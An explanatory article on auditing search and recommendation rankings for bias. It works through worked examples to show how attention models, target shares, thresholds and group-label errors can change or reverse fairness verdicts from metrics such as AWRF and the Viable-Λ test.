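# Auditing search and recommendation rankings: what fairness metrics can and cannot show without data on user attention

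## Who measures bias in a ranking, and what can each party see?

A recruiter searches a hiring site for electrical engineers, and the site returns a ranked list of six men and four women. The women are at positions 4, 7, 8 and 10. Whether this list is biased against women depends on how bias is defined and on facts that the list doesn't show.

The list is called a ranking. Software called the ranker gives each candidate a score, usually an estimate of how well that person fits the search, and sorts the candidates by score. Web search engines, shopping sites and social media feeds work similarly. The company or public body that runs such a service is its operator.

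Order matters because people look more at the top. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, cite an estimate that the first result on Google Search gets about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The pattern largely holds even when the order of the results is reversed, so the top result gets part of its clicks because of its position. This tendency of users to look at and click on higher positions more, regardless of what appears there, is called position bias. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Eyes on the Ranker* that it can turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in attention.

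The attention distribution is the share of users' attention that each position in a ranking receives, with the shares adding up to 1. The women's exposure is the sum of the shares for the positions they hold. If recruiters read all ten profiles with equal care, each position gets 10% of the attention and the four women together get 40%. If the top three positions instead get 70% and the other seven split the rest evenly, the four women, who all rank below third, get about 17%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about recruiters. An assumed distribution is called an attention model, and people who lack the true distribution have to use one.

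Whether 17% is too little depends on the target share, the share of exposure the group ought to receive. If women make up 40% of the qualified candidates on the site, 40% is an obvious choice, but someone who thinks the site has failed to attract women engineers may want a higher figure. The calculation also needs group labels, meaning a record or a guess of who belongs to which group. Hiring sites seldom display a candidate's gender or race, so the labels are often guesses.

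### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls the list biased may mean that the ranker treats equal candidates differently because of their group. They would then expect the profile at position 7 to rise if its name were changed to a man's and nothing else changed. This claim of unequal treatment is about what the ranker responds to, so its truth doesn't depend on how recruiters read the list.

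Another person may mean that women get less exposure than their target share. Such a gap can arise without unequal treatment based on gender, for instance if the ranker rewards unbroken years of employment and fewer women have them. An operator can also use group labels to close a gap. LinkedIn staff described such a step in 2019, and *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, explains it. At each position, the software picks the best-scoring candidate from whichever group is furthest behind, so it never compares the scores of people from different groups. People can call this a remedy or unequal treatment, and measuring exposure won't settle which it is.

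The remaining claim is that the group has worse outcomes, such as fewer jobs, clicks or sales. An audit that measures only outcomes can miss differences earlier in the process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, women reached the shortlist 7.43% of the time, compared with 9.45% for men.

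A gap in outcomes also doesn't show that the ranker caused it. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, followed 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts for most of a month. Once they compared whole accounts, they found no significant difference in views per follower between the opposing sides. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos did draw more reactions per view, but that difference seems to come from the audience. View counts depend on both what TikTok distributed and what people chose to watch, and separating the two would require the company's logs.

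Sapiezynski and colleagues write that without the true attention distribution, nobody can determine with certainty whether search results are biased. Their claim is about exposure and does not apply to unequal treatment.

### Who does the measuring

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its inner workings and possible effects. People independent of the operator conduct external audits, usually from the visible outputs alone. An operator self-assessment is the operator's own measurement of its ranking, made with internal data.

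In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), Osoba, He and colleagues, who all worked at LinkedIn, measured how one of the company's systems ranks members of historically marginalised racial and ethnic groups. They compared people in neighbouring positions to see whether the lower-placed one turned out to be more relevant. They reported low bias, with no sign of unjustified placement in the top six ranks. An outsider could not repeat the calculation because it requires the members' identities and the company's records of how relevant each result proved to be.

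Much auditing falls between these two kinds, partly because the company being audited may pay the auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the city's page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer hires the independent auditor, who must test for disparate impact by sex, race or ethnicity, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Compliance seems low. Galdón-Clavell cites a survey of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit report.

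The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits at least once a year at their own expense, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first of these audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditorsed followed a general assurance standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed staff, watched procedures and re-ran some of them. Their methods differed considerably between platforms, and the technical depth was low. Solarova and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and about circular evidence. Earlier research had found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had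 never commented on anything. An auditor who accepts such explanations without checking them repeats the platform's mistake.

Other audits use material supplied by the operator and are limited by what the operator leaves out or never had. Galdón-Clavell worked with about 497,000 of the agency's internal records, which covered five years and showed how far each candidate got with each vacancy. But the search platform belonged to a vendor, TalentClue, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see how it matched and ranked people. The agency also kept no record of the profiles that a search had left out. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the recommender code that X had published, about 615,000 lines, and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release.

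Writers disagree about what counts as an "external" auditor. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), call an auditor "external" if the organisation hires it and "third-party" if it does not. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) is closer to the narrower usage adopted above, under which an auditor paid by the company may not count as external. The narrower usage seems more useful for rankings, because a hired auditor often has better data but also an incentive to please the company.

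### How outsiders collect data

The simplest method is scraping, where a program visits the service and records what it displays. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) recommends it for descriptive statements, such as what proportion of results contain a given term, and for comparing groups. Behzad and colleagues scraped LinkedIn's recruiter search through a Recruiter Lite subscription costing $170 a month, and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates across 78 queries. The subscription showed them at most 1,000 candidates per query and hid the details of anyone too distant in the account holder's network. They could not see who was looking for work. When a candidate disappeared from the results from one day to the next, they could not tell whether the candidate had been hired or the ranker had reordered the list. They inferred gender from first names, and these labels matched a manual check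 of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time.

Auditors can also set up test accounts, often called sock puppets, and have software behave like a user with chosen habits. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes one such system, which captures everything the platform sends to the browser in the exact order of delivery. The auditor controls what the "user" does, but the findings may not hold for real people, as *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) explains. Language models now operate some of these accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes accounts of this kind with personas drawn from survey data. More realistic test accounts make the displayed list more realistic, but they don't show how human readers spread their attention over it.

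Auditors can use matched pairs for a narrower test. They submit two profiles that are identical except for a marker of group membership, such as the name, and compare where they rank. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe a test by Chen and others in which two résumés that differed only in gender appeared in adjacent positions on a résumé search engine. In work summarised by Rezk and colleagues, Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names on identical CVs and ranked the versions against a job description. For this comparison, auditors need only the two positions, not information about who reads the list.

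Finally, users can donate their own data, such as the history that a platform keeps on them. This is the only common method that can give an outsider a record of what real people saw and clicked. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) warns that enough people have to take part and that the platform may not cooperate.

### Who can see what

Which of the three claims a party can support (unequal treatment, an exposure gap, or a gap in outcomes) depends first on what that party can see.

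| | External auditor | Auditor with data from the operator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed list | Yes, for the auditor's own searches and accounts | As far as the operator supplies it | Yes, for all users |
| Full candidate pool | Rarely; LinkedIn's cheaper subscription stops at 1,000 results | Sometimes; the Barcelona agency had no record of excluded profiles | Usually, unless a vendor runs the search |
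| Group labels | Guesses from names or photos | Recorded labels with gaps; 24% of the Barcelona records lacked gender | Partial; LinkedIn has race or ethnicity for about 6% of US members and estimates the rest |
| Ranking features | Only what a profile displays | Sometimes, and seldom all of them | Yes, unless a vendor owns the ranker |
| Clicks and viewing time | Only from people who donate data | If the operator supplies them | Yes, in its logs |
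| Power to randomise the order | Only in studies with recruited users | Only if the operator agrees | Yes |

Even the operator of a ranking lacks some of the data needed to measure bias. LinkedIn has to estimate race and ethnicity from surnames and places of residence. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that clicks only approximate what users see, because a recruiter can read a profile closely and move on without clicking. An operator with perfect logs therefore still has to infer how users distribute their attention.

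The last row sets the operator apart. The operator can swap two candidates at random and measure how their clicks change, which shows how much the position itself contributes. Outsiders have sometimes been able to run randomized experiments too. During the 2020 US election, researchers randomly varied the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users on the platforms themselves. Ibrahim and Girmay advise that an external audit without the operator's cooperation should report bounded, correlational conclusions. This seems right for exposure and outcomes. It is too strict for matched pairs, where the auditor decides which profile carries which name and so runs a small experiment without the operator's help.

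## How does a fairness metric turn a ranked list into a verdict?

Suppose the recruiter's search for electrical engineers returns a different list of ten, with women at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10 and men at ranks 2 to 7. If the women's target is 40% of the attention, whether they reach it depends on how much rank 1 attracts compared with the bottom three ranks.

### Four inputs and a sum

The metric that Sapiezynski and colleagues propose makes the auditor state each assumption separately. The auditor starts with the group labels, written g, which are 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A label can also be a probability, so a candidate with an ambiguous first name might get 0.6. Each rank's share of the attention is its weight, w. The women's exposure is then the sum of weight times label:

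exposure = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₁₀g₁₀

For this list, that is the weights of ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10 added together. The auditor also needs a target share and a rule for comparing it with the exposure. The rule consists of a distance between the two and a threshold above which the auditor calls the list unfair. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, named the distance attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF. (Sapiezynski and colleagues use it inside a larger procedure, the Viable-Λ test, which looks for any attention model that would make the list fair.)

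Choosing the weights is the difficult part. A common choice is geometric attention, where each position gets a fixed fraction less than the one above. This corresponds to a recruiter who reads from the top and stops after each profile with probability λ. The weight of rank r is λ(1−λ)^(r−1), divided by the total for all ten ranks so that the shares add up to 1. With λ = 0.5, attention halves at each position, and the recruiter reads about two profiles on average. With λ = 0.1, attention falls by 10% at each position, and on a long list the recruiter would read about ten. Another common choice is the logarithmic discount, which weights each rank by 1/log₂(rank+1), again scaled to add up to 1.

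| Attention model | Share of rank 1 | Share of ranks 8 to 10 together | Women's exposure | Difference from 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 10% | 30% | 40% | none |
| Geometric, λ = 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 35% | 5 points below |
| Logarithmic discount | 22% | 20% | 42% | 2 points above |
| Geometric, λ = 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 51% | 11 points above |

Auditors would conclude that women get too much exposure if they believe recruiters read only a couple of profiles, and too little if they believe recruiters read most of the page.

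Researchers widely use the logarithmic discount, but the reasons for it have little to do with how people read. It comes from nDCG, a standard measure of search quality that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. Sapiezynski and colleagues object that the weight falls far too slowly down the list. On a list of 1,000 results, the first gets only about ten times the weight of the last, so the last ten together count for about as much as the first. The discount also has no adjustable parameter, so the auditor has to assume that people read a social media feed and a page of job candidates in the same way.

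The logarithmic discount also has more than one version. TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, adopted AWRF for one of its tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes TREC's version, which gives ranks 1 and 2 the same weight and lowers the weight from rank 3 onward. For the ten candidates, this version puts the women's exposure at 37%, below the target, whereas the usual formula puts it above.

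### From a distance to a verdict

Whether a gap of 5 points counts as unfair depends on the threshold. Sapiezynski and colleagues treat the list as a random sample from a larger pool and measure the gap in standard errors. In their case studies, they mostly use one standard error as the threshold. For ten candidates and a 40% target, one standard error is about 15 points, so every row in the table passes. For a list of 100, it is about 5 points, so a gap of 11 points would fail and the 5-point shortfall, which is 4.7 before rounding, would just pass.

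This threshold has a weakness when attention falls steeply with rank. The standard error depends on the number of candidates, as if each contributed equally to the result, but with λ = 0.5 the person at rank 1 accounts for half of the exposure. Randomly shuffling the ten candidates would give the women an average exposure of 40%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points at λ = 0.5 and 5 points at λ = 0.1. Both results for the example list are therefore well within what chance could produce. On a list of 100, an auditor who fixed λ at 0.5 and kept the threshold of one standard error would fail a random ranker about nine times in ten. Under a steep attention model, the auditor needs many lists before a gap is more than weak evidence of unfairness.

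The choice of distance can also hide which group is losing. The sign of a plain difference shows the direction, but many versions of AWRF use an unsigned distance. The TREC version, for example, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In the example list, the two attention models give gaps of 11 and 5 points in opposite directions. Without the signs, a reader would see that the gaps differ in size but not that they disadvantage different groups.

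*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) checks eleven metrics against thirteen properties one might want them to have. AWRF satisfies only one, that its scores stay within a fixed range. Some of the failures seem harmless. For example, moving a woman up the list can worsen the AWRF score, but one would expect that if women already have more than their target share. More importantly for audits, the scores depend on the length of the list and the size of the groups, so an auditor can't safely compare a score for nurses with a score for engineers.

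This especially disadvantages small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the pool and has a target of 5%, its shortfall cannot exceed 5 percentage points, even if it gets no exposure. Schumacher and colleagues found that most of the metrics they tested gave better scores to rankings that put the minority last than to those that put the majority last. They advise caution in using these metrics where a minority already faces discrimination.

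An evaluator can also compare systems without setting a threshold. In the TREC task, systems ranked Wikipedia articles that needed editing, and the fairness score, AWRF, concerned the gender and location of the articles' subjects. Ekstrand and colleagues multiplied each system's AWRF score by its relevance score. The winning entry scored 0.499 for fairness and the runner-up scored 0.525, so the winner came first because of its higher relevance score. This procedure identifies a better system but doesn't establish that any system is fair.

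### The attention models inside other metrics

Metrics that don't mention attention still rely on an assumption about it. The simplest metric is the top-k share, the fraction of the first k results that belong to the group. An auditor who uses it is in effect assuming that people read the first k results with equal care and never look further. The choice of k can change the result greatly. In the example list, women's share is 100% of the top one, 33% of the top three, 14% of the top seven and 40% of the top ten. LinkedIn's skew measure also starts from top-k shares.

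Yang and Stoyanovich tried to avoid choosing a single k. As Schumacher and colleagues explain, their metrics compare the group's share in the top 10, the top 20, the top 30 and so on with its share in the whole list. They give more weight to the gaps for shorter prefixes, add up the weighted gaps, and divide the sum by its largest possible value. People near the top still get extra weight because they appear in more prefixes. But order within each block of ten makes no difference, so a list of only ten people scores as perfectly fair in any order.

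An auditor can instead use every rank as a cut-off. The example list then has too many women in its first two prefixes and too few in the next seven. Metrics that do this count both kinds of gap as unfairness, but in AWRF the first woman's high position can offset the low positions of the three at ranks 8 to 10. Those three gain nothing from her position, so whether it should offset theirs is a question about fairness that data on attention cannot answer.

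A related metric, FAIR, comes from a constraint that Zehlike and colleagues proposed. It tests whether each prefix of the list has so few women that chance would be an unlikely explanation. The example list does worst at rank 7, where only one of the first seven candidates is a woman. If each place went to a woman with probability 40%, the first seven places would include at most one woman about 16% of the time, so the list passes at the usual significance levels. FAIR never penalises a list for having too many women.

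Singh and Joachims account for merit by dividing the women's average exposure by their average relevance to the search and comparing the result with the same figure for men. They model attention with the logarithmic discount. If the men and women in the example are equally relevant on average, the women get 8% more exposure relative to their relevance than the men do. If the women are on average 20% more relevant, they get about 10% less. Singh and Joachims called the ratio of the two figures "disparate treatment". Raj and Ekstrand renamed it because they regard exposure as an impact of the system rather than a treatment.

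The verdict from a merit-based fairness metric can depend on the scale used to score relevance. Schumacher and colleagues took relevance scores for Wikipedia articles from an earlier TREC task and added the same constant to every score. This left the order of the articles and the differences between their scores unchanged, but for two of the five queries they show, it moved all four merit-based metrics from one side of parity to the other. An outside auditor who has to invent a relevance scale could therefore determine the verdict by the choice of scale.

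In any single ranking, one of two equally good candidates has to come first and will get more attention. Biega and colleagues therefore measure fairness by adding up the attention each person receives over many searches and comparing the total with that person's relevance, as the system itself estimates it. They assume that attention falls geometrically with rank. An operator can be fair under this measure by rotating equally good candidates through the top place.

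Diaz and colleagues also look across many rankings, but they derive the target from an ideal ranker, which puts more relevant candidates first and orders equally relevant ones at random. Their metric, expected exposure, measures how far each group's average exposure is from what the ideal ranker would give it. It can use geometric weights or a model in which readers are more likely to stop after a good result.

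The attention model then affects the target as well as the exposure. If the four women in the example were the four best candidates, the ideal ranker would place them at ranks 1 to 4. Their target share of attention would be 94% with λ = 0.5, but only 53% with λ = 0.1.

### Do the metrics agree?

If all these metrics put systems in roughly the same order, the choice between them would matter little to an auditor comparing the fairness of two hiring sites, or of a new ranker and an old one. Raj and Ekstrand tested whether they do by applying the metrics to the same rankings. One data set contained book recommendations from four algorithms for 5,000 users of GoodReads, a site for readers, and the protected group was women authors. The others came from TREC tasks on searching for scholarly articles, each with 5 to 23 competing systems, and the groups were based on the economic development of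 the authors' countries.

The metrics ordered the systems quite differently, and pairs that agreed on one data set often disagreed on another. In the 2020 paper, the most consistent pair was one of the expected-exposure metrics and AWRF with an equal target for both groups. In the later version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), it was FAIR and AWRF. This change suggests that even the limited agreement depends on the set-up. The 2020 paper excluded Yang and Stoyanovich's metrics from its comparison because they did not work when group labels were missing.

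The later version also varied the settings. Almost all the metrics were sensitive to the stopping probability, which sets how steeply geometric attention falls. The most sensitive was a merit-based ratio that divides each group's attention-weighted relevance by its total relevance. Switching to a different family of attention models had a large effect on that ratio and on one of the expected-exposure metrics. Raj and Ekstrand conclude that this sensitivity makes the metrics harder to use. Their data came from experiments in book recommendation and scholarly search, so the size of the effect could differ on a hiring site, though the ten-candidate example gives little reason to expect the effect to disappear.

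Fairness verdicts can also differ when the attention model stays fixed. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the logarithmic discount throughout and measured how unequally exposure was spread among providers, such as the sellers on a shopping site. Their index, from welfare economics, has a parameter that sets which inequalities count most. Low values give most weight to providers who get very little exposure, and high values to those who get a great deal. On three data sets, methods for making recommendations fairer repeatedly changed order as the parameter varied. Even perfect data on attention would not settle which method was fairest, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about neglected providers or dominant ones.

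Li and colleagues also split the inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. Two methods with similar total inequality could have very different splits. A group can receive its exact target share of exposure while a few of its members get nearly all of it. In the example with λ = 0.5, the woman at rank 1 gets almost 99% of women's total exposure. AWRF can't detect this because it adds up the group's exposure regardless of who receives it.

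*What's in a Query* (2025), by Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, criticises measures that add up attention over many searches. These measures usually compare only averages, so they miss differences in how attention is distributed from one search to the next. They also treat all attention as welcome. A doctor who ranks first in a search for badly reviewed doctors gains nothing, but the position still counts as exposure. When Balagopalan and colleagues accounted for whether a query was favourable, every measure they tested changed, and rankings often looked less fair than before. They call this risk "fairwashing". Two of their four data sets were synthetic, and language models supplied some of the scores for the others, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is on real services.

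Researchers know less about how incomplete data affects these measures. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested measures of recommendation quality by removing users and items, but it found no such tests for measures of fairness to individual items. For fairness to users, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared measures of fairness to individuals with measures of fairness to groups, and found that no measure of one kind could reliably replace a measure of the other.

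With this many options, an auditor who chose the metric after seeing the results could probably find one to support either verdict. Choosing the metric, the attention model and the threshold in advance would help, as would reporting the result for several attention models.

### Choosing the target share

The choice of target can change the verdict just as easily as the attention weights can, though the weights get most of the scrutiny in this literature. With λ = 0.1, the women in the example get 35% of the exposure. That is 5 percentage points below a target of 40%, 15 below a target of 50%, and 5 above a target of 30%.

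Outside statistics sometimes provide a target. Sapiezynski and colleagues give the example of U.S. nurses, among whom women outnumber men by about 9.5 to 1. But nobody publishes the gender balance of Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with at least three years of experience. For searches like that, they suggest using the group's share of the list that the site returns as the target. This method needs no outside data and adjusts to each query.

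Taking the target from the ranked list also means the metric can't detect anything that happened before the ranking. Suppose 100 people are qualified, 40 of them women, and a filter removes half of the women before the ranker starts. Women now make up 20 of the remaining 80, so the target is 25%. If the ranker gives them 25% of the exposure, the metric shows no gap, even though that is 15 points below their 40% share of the original pool. Sapiezynski and colleagues acknowledge that their test then measures only how well the ranking reflects the operator's picture of the population. They recommend first auditing how the site selects candidates, which an outsider can rarely do.

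A list also always passes if the auditor sets a group's target to its share of the visible list and gives every position the same weight, because the group's exposure then equals that share. An auditor who uses this target and assumes that people read short lists in full will therefore find every short list fair.

Equal shares don't rely on the operator's data, but they ignore real differences in who is available. Ekstrand and colleagues faced this choice with Wikipedia. If the target matched the existing relevant articles, a system could score well by reproducing Wikipedia's known gaps in coverage. An equal target would ignore the possibility that some topics really involve one group more than another. They averaged the two kinds of target, using equal shares for gender and the world's population for location. They call this a compromise, since no data exist on what coverage would look like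 without bias in Wikipedia or in society. A hiring audit could do something similar, but the auditor would have to defend the choice on policy grounds, and a critic who favored a different policy could reject the verdict without disputing the measurements.

### Errors in group labels

Auditors who guess gender from names or photographs make mistakes, and the effect on the audit depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of women and 5% of men at every rank. If the target is calculated from the same labels, the mistakes affect both sides of the comparison and shrink every gap by a tenth. A true shortfall of 10 points then appears as 9, which makes the audit slightly too lenient.

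If the target comes from elsewhere, such as a census, the same mistakes do more harm. Suppose a group receives exactly its target of 10% of the exposure. The classifier misses a few of its members but wrongly adds many more people from the larger group, so the measured exposure becomes 14% and the group seems to get more than its share. This error grows as the group gets smaller, so an auditor could easily miss a real shortfall for a small minority.

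Error rates may also differ between groups. Sapiezynski and colleagues used Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, on photographs from a dating site. The inferred gender differed from the stated gender for 13% of the profiles the service identified as white and 8% of those it identified as Black. If a service mislabels one group more often, the measured exposure can be too high or too low, and the auditor can't tell which without checking some labels against the truth.

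Auditors can sometimes use estimated probabilities in place of definite group labels. Sapiezynski and colleagues did this for the 8% of candidates in a résumé data set whose first names were ambiguous, whom the original researchers had left out. This works if the probabilities are accurate for the people in the list. Jaenich (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, warns that counting predicted labels becomes unreliable when a classifier is applied to a population unlike the one it was trained on. That could happen if an auditor applied a classifier trained on American names to a search that returned mostly Chinese engineers. Jaenich's alternative estimates the size of each group directly rather than simply counting individual labels, and it did better than existing methods in the tests.

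Auditors must also choose how to handle missing group labels. In the TREC task with a single ranking per query, Ekstrand and colleagues ignored articles whose groups were entirely unknown. In a second task, with many rankings per query, they treated "unknown" as a separate group. Leaving people out can greatly change the result when attention falls steeply with rank. If the woman at rank 1 in the example had no label and the auditor dropped her, the women's exposure with λ = 0.5 would fall from 51% to about 1%.

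The attention model also determines how much each labelling mistake matters. With λ = 0.5, mistaking the woman at rank 1 for a man lowers the women's exposure by 50 points, while the same mistake at rank 10 lowers it by a tenth of a point. With λ = 0.1, the reductions are 15 and 6 points. An auditor who has time to check only a few labels by hand should start at the top of the list.

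## Can one ranking be biased both for and against the same group?

A ranking can be biased both for and against the same group if bias means missing a target share of exposure. The hypothetical ten-candidate list with women at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10 puts women's exposure above a 40% target if recruiters read a couple of profiles and below it if they read most of the page. Sapiezynski and colleagues found similar reversals in real lists. Their 2019 study applied a procedure they call the Viable-Λ test to lists from a résumé search engine, a dating service and Google.

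In this test, the auditor works out which attention models would make the list fair and then checks whether people read that way, without picking one model in advance.

### How the test works

The auditor needs the usual group labels, target share, distance and threshold, plus a family of attention models. The family is a formula with one or more adjustable numbers, written Λ. Sapiezynski and colleagues use geometric attention, where λ is the only adjustable number. They suggest two alternatives that also fall steeply, the log-series and truncated Pareto distributions, and say that a real audit may need a different choice. For short lists, they would instead assume that people read everything, because working memory holds about seven items.

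Next, a program calculates the group's exposure at values of λ across an allowed range. For the ten candidates, the women's exposure is 40% when λ is close to zero, since attention is then almost even. It falls to about 34% near λ = 0.2, returns to 40% near λ = 0.37 and keeps rising as the woman at rank 1 gets more of the attention. The list therefore meets the target exactly if recruiters read all ten profiles with equal care, or if they read fewer than three on average. With a threshold of one standard error, which is 15 percentage points for a list this short, every λ up to about 0.55 passes.

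The auditor then compares the passing values with evidence about users. A list is unfair if no λ in the range passes, or if the only values that pass describe readers who don't exist. (The paper's formal definition requires both conditions at once, which is impossible, since a list with no passing λ has none to compare with real users. The introduction makes the intention clear.)

Sapiezynski and colleagues recommend using whatever the auditor knows about users to narrow the range of λ, because a wide range lets lists pass under absurd assumptions. In their hypothetical experiment, 16 users view an average of 27 results, with a standard deviation of 12, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 21 to 33 results. The average number viewed is roughly 1/λ, so λ lies between about 0.03 and 0.05. The paper gives the upper limit as 0.47, apparently because of a misplaced decimal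 point. A λ of 0.47 would mean that users view only about two results on average.

### Why not the logarithmic discount?

Sapiezynski and colleagues object to the logarithmic discount because it has no adjustable parameter and because it falls slowly. The first objection rules it out here, since the test consists of varying such a parameter. The second is already a problem on a list of 100, where the discount gives the last eight results together more attention than the first result.

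Later researchers adopted the exposure formula, under the name AWRF, and often put the logarithmic discount back. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which each system ranked 1,000 Wikipedia articles for each query. Under TREC's version of the discount, the first ten articles get only about 4% of the attention, and the last ten together get about as much as the first one alone. That may suit the task's scenario, in which many volunteer editors share a work list, but it would be a poor description of how people use a search engine.

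The formula is still in use. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), which concerns algorithms that predict connections in a network, combines it with a logarithmic discount. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses TREC's version to compare AI systems that reorder search results. Raj and Ekstrand recommend AWRF for single rankings partly because it works with different attention models. But a score calculated from one set of weights can't show whether another plausible set would reverse the conclusion, which was the main point of the 2019 study.

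### Résumés

The résumé data came from *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), for which Chen, Ma and colleagues searched Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. Sapiezynski and colleagues started with 692 non-empty lists from one résumé search engine and kept the 412 with at least 100 candidates. They set the target for each list to women's share of that list.

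At a threshold of one standard error, about 92% of the lists passed with at least one value of λ. The other 8% failed at every value tried, with 6% of all lists appearing unfair to women and 3% to men (figures are rounded). At two standard errors, every list passed.

They also fixed λ at nine values, representing recruiters who view between 10% and 50% of the list on average. At every value, women were underrepresented in more lists than men were. So the overall direction of the bias did not reverse here, although it may have done so in individual lists.

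### Dating profiles

The dating data came from one researcher's account. A script repeated the same query every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles each. The lists contained only 4,407 different people, so each person appeared about 15 times on average. The face-analysis service Face++ inferred race from the photographs, and the analysis compared Black profiles with all others.

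The first result depended on the target share. Black profiles made up 13% of the 4,407 people but 16% of the average list, so the lists clearly overrepresented them against a target of 13%. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that the service may display Black profiles more often to compensate for fewer clicks. They then used the share that the service displayed as the target, to test the order of the lists separately from who got into them.

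With this target, most lists passed at every λ, but the direction of the failures changed. Under the steepest attention, more lists were unfair to Black users than to non-Black users. If people viewed 30% to 45% of the results on average, more lists favored Black users. Under the flattest attention, the two kinds of failure were about equally common. The reason was who came first. White profiles held the top position in 54% of the lists, though they made up 48% of the profiles displayed on average, while Black profiles were more common than expected in the other high positions. (In describing this case, the paper calls the steepest curves those with the smallest λ. Its formula implies the opposite, as does its account of the web searches.)

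Counting unfair lists can itself produce some of this pattern. Even in random order, a small group seldom holds first place, so if attention drops steeply with rank, the group gets too little exposure in most lists and far too much in a few. With λ = 0.5 and 16% Black profiles in random order, Black profiles would fall short of their target exposure by more than one standard error in about 59% of lists and exceed it by that much in about 30%. The study used attention curves that drop less steeply, so the effect there would be smaller. Averaging exposure across all the lists would avoid the problem.

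Sapiezynski and colleagues combined lists in groups of up to 19. Fewer combinations failed as they combined more lists, but they needed more lists when attention fell more steeply with rank. The idea of taking turns at the top comes from *Equity of Attention* (2018), by Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, but a turn helps only if somebody sees it. The script opened the dating service 96 times a day, while a real user who opens it once gets only one list.

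### Political searches

The Google case had no disadvantaged group. Each result had a score for the politics of the people who share links to its website, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans), and the target was an average of 0. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) had calculated the scores in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* from the links that registered voters posted on Twitter. For example, Wikipedia's English site scored −0.22 and YouTube 0.13.

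From 1,443 searches, Sapiezynski and colleagues chose three that best showed why attention matters:

| Search | Results | Flatter attention | Steeper attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "financial regulation" | Mostly apolitical | Neutral | Neutral |
| "obamacare continue" | Three from highly conservative sites, but three of the first four lean liberal, including the top one | Leans conservative | Leans liberal |
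| "medicare reform" | Almost all lean liberal, but the top one is strongly conservative | Leans liberal | Leans conservative |

A small change in how attention is distributed can reverse a page's lean. Suppose the first result scores 0.6 and the other nine score −0.1 each. With even attention, the average is −0.03, slightly liberal. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.25, conservative. The average becomes conservative once the first result gets more than one seventh of the attention. If the first result on Google gets a share of attention close to its estimated share of clicks, about 30%, this page leans conservative.

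The three searches show that reversals occur, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose them as striking examples. The researchers also skipped the threshold step, so it's unclear whether any of the leans was large enough to matter. Finally, the score applies to a whole website, so an even-handed Wikipedia article counts as slightly liberal because of who shares links to Wikipedia.

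*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* provides some evidence that the top and bottom of Google's results differ more generally. In that study, 187 people installed a browser extension that recorded their results pages, and results near the bottom leaned further left than those near the top. An auditor who assumed that attention falls faster down the page would therefore tend to rate the same pages as leaning further right.

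### Can the test reject anything?

In the résumé case, the target was the group's share of the list. With that target, every list passes under even attention, and a small enough λ makes attention nearly even. So the test cannot reject any list unless the auditor rules out small values of λ.

The most lopsided ranking of 60 men and 40 women puts all the men first. With λ = 0.004, this list still passes at one standard error, because attention falls by only 0.4% per position and the first man gets about one and a half times as much as the last woman. With λ = 0.02, the women get only 19% of the exposure, less than half their target, and the list fails badly. An auditor therefore needs the lower limit on λ to call the list unfair.

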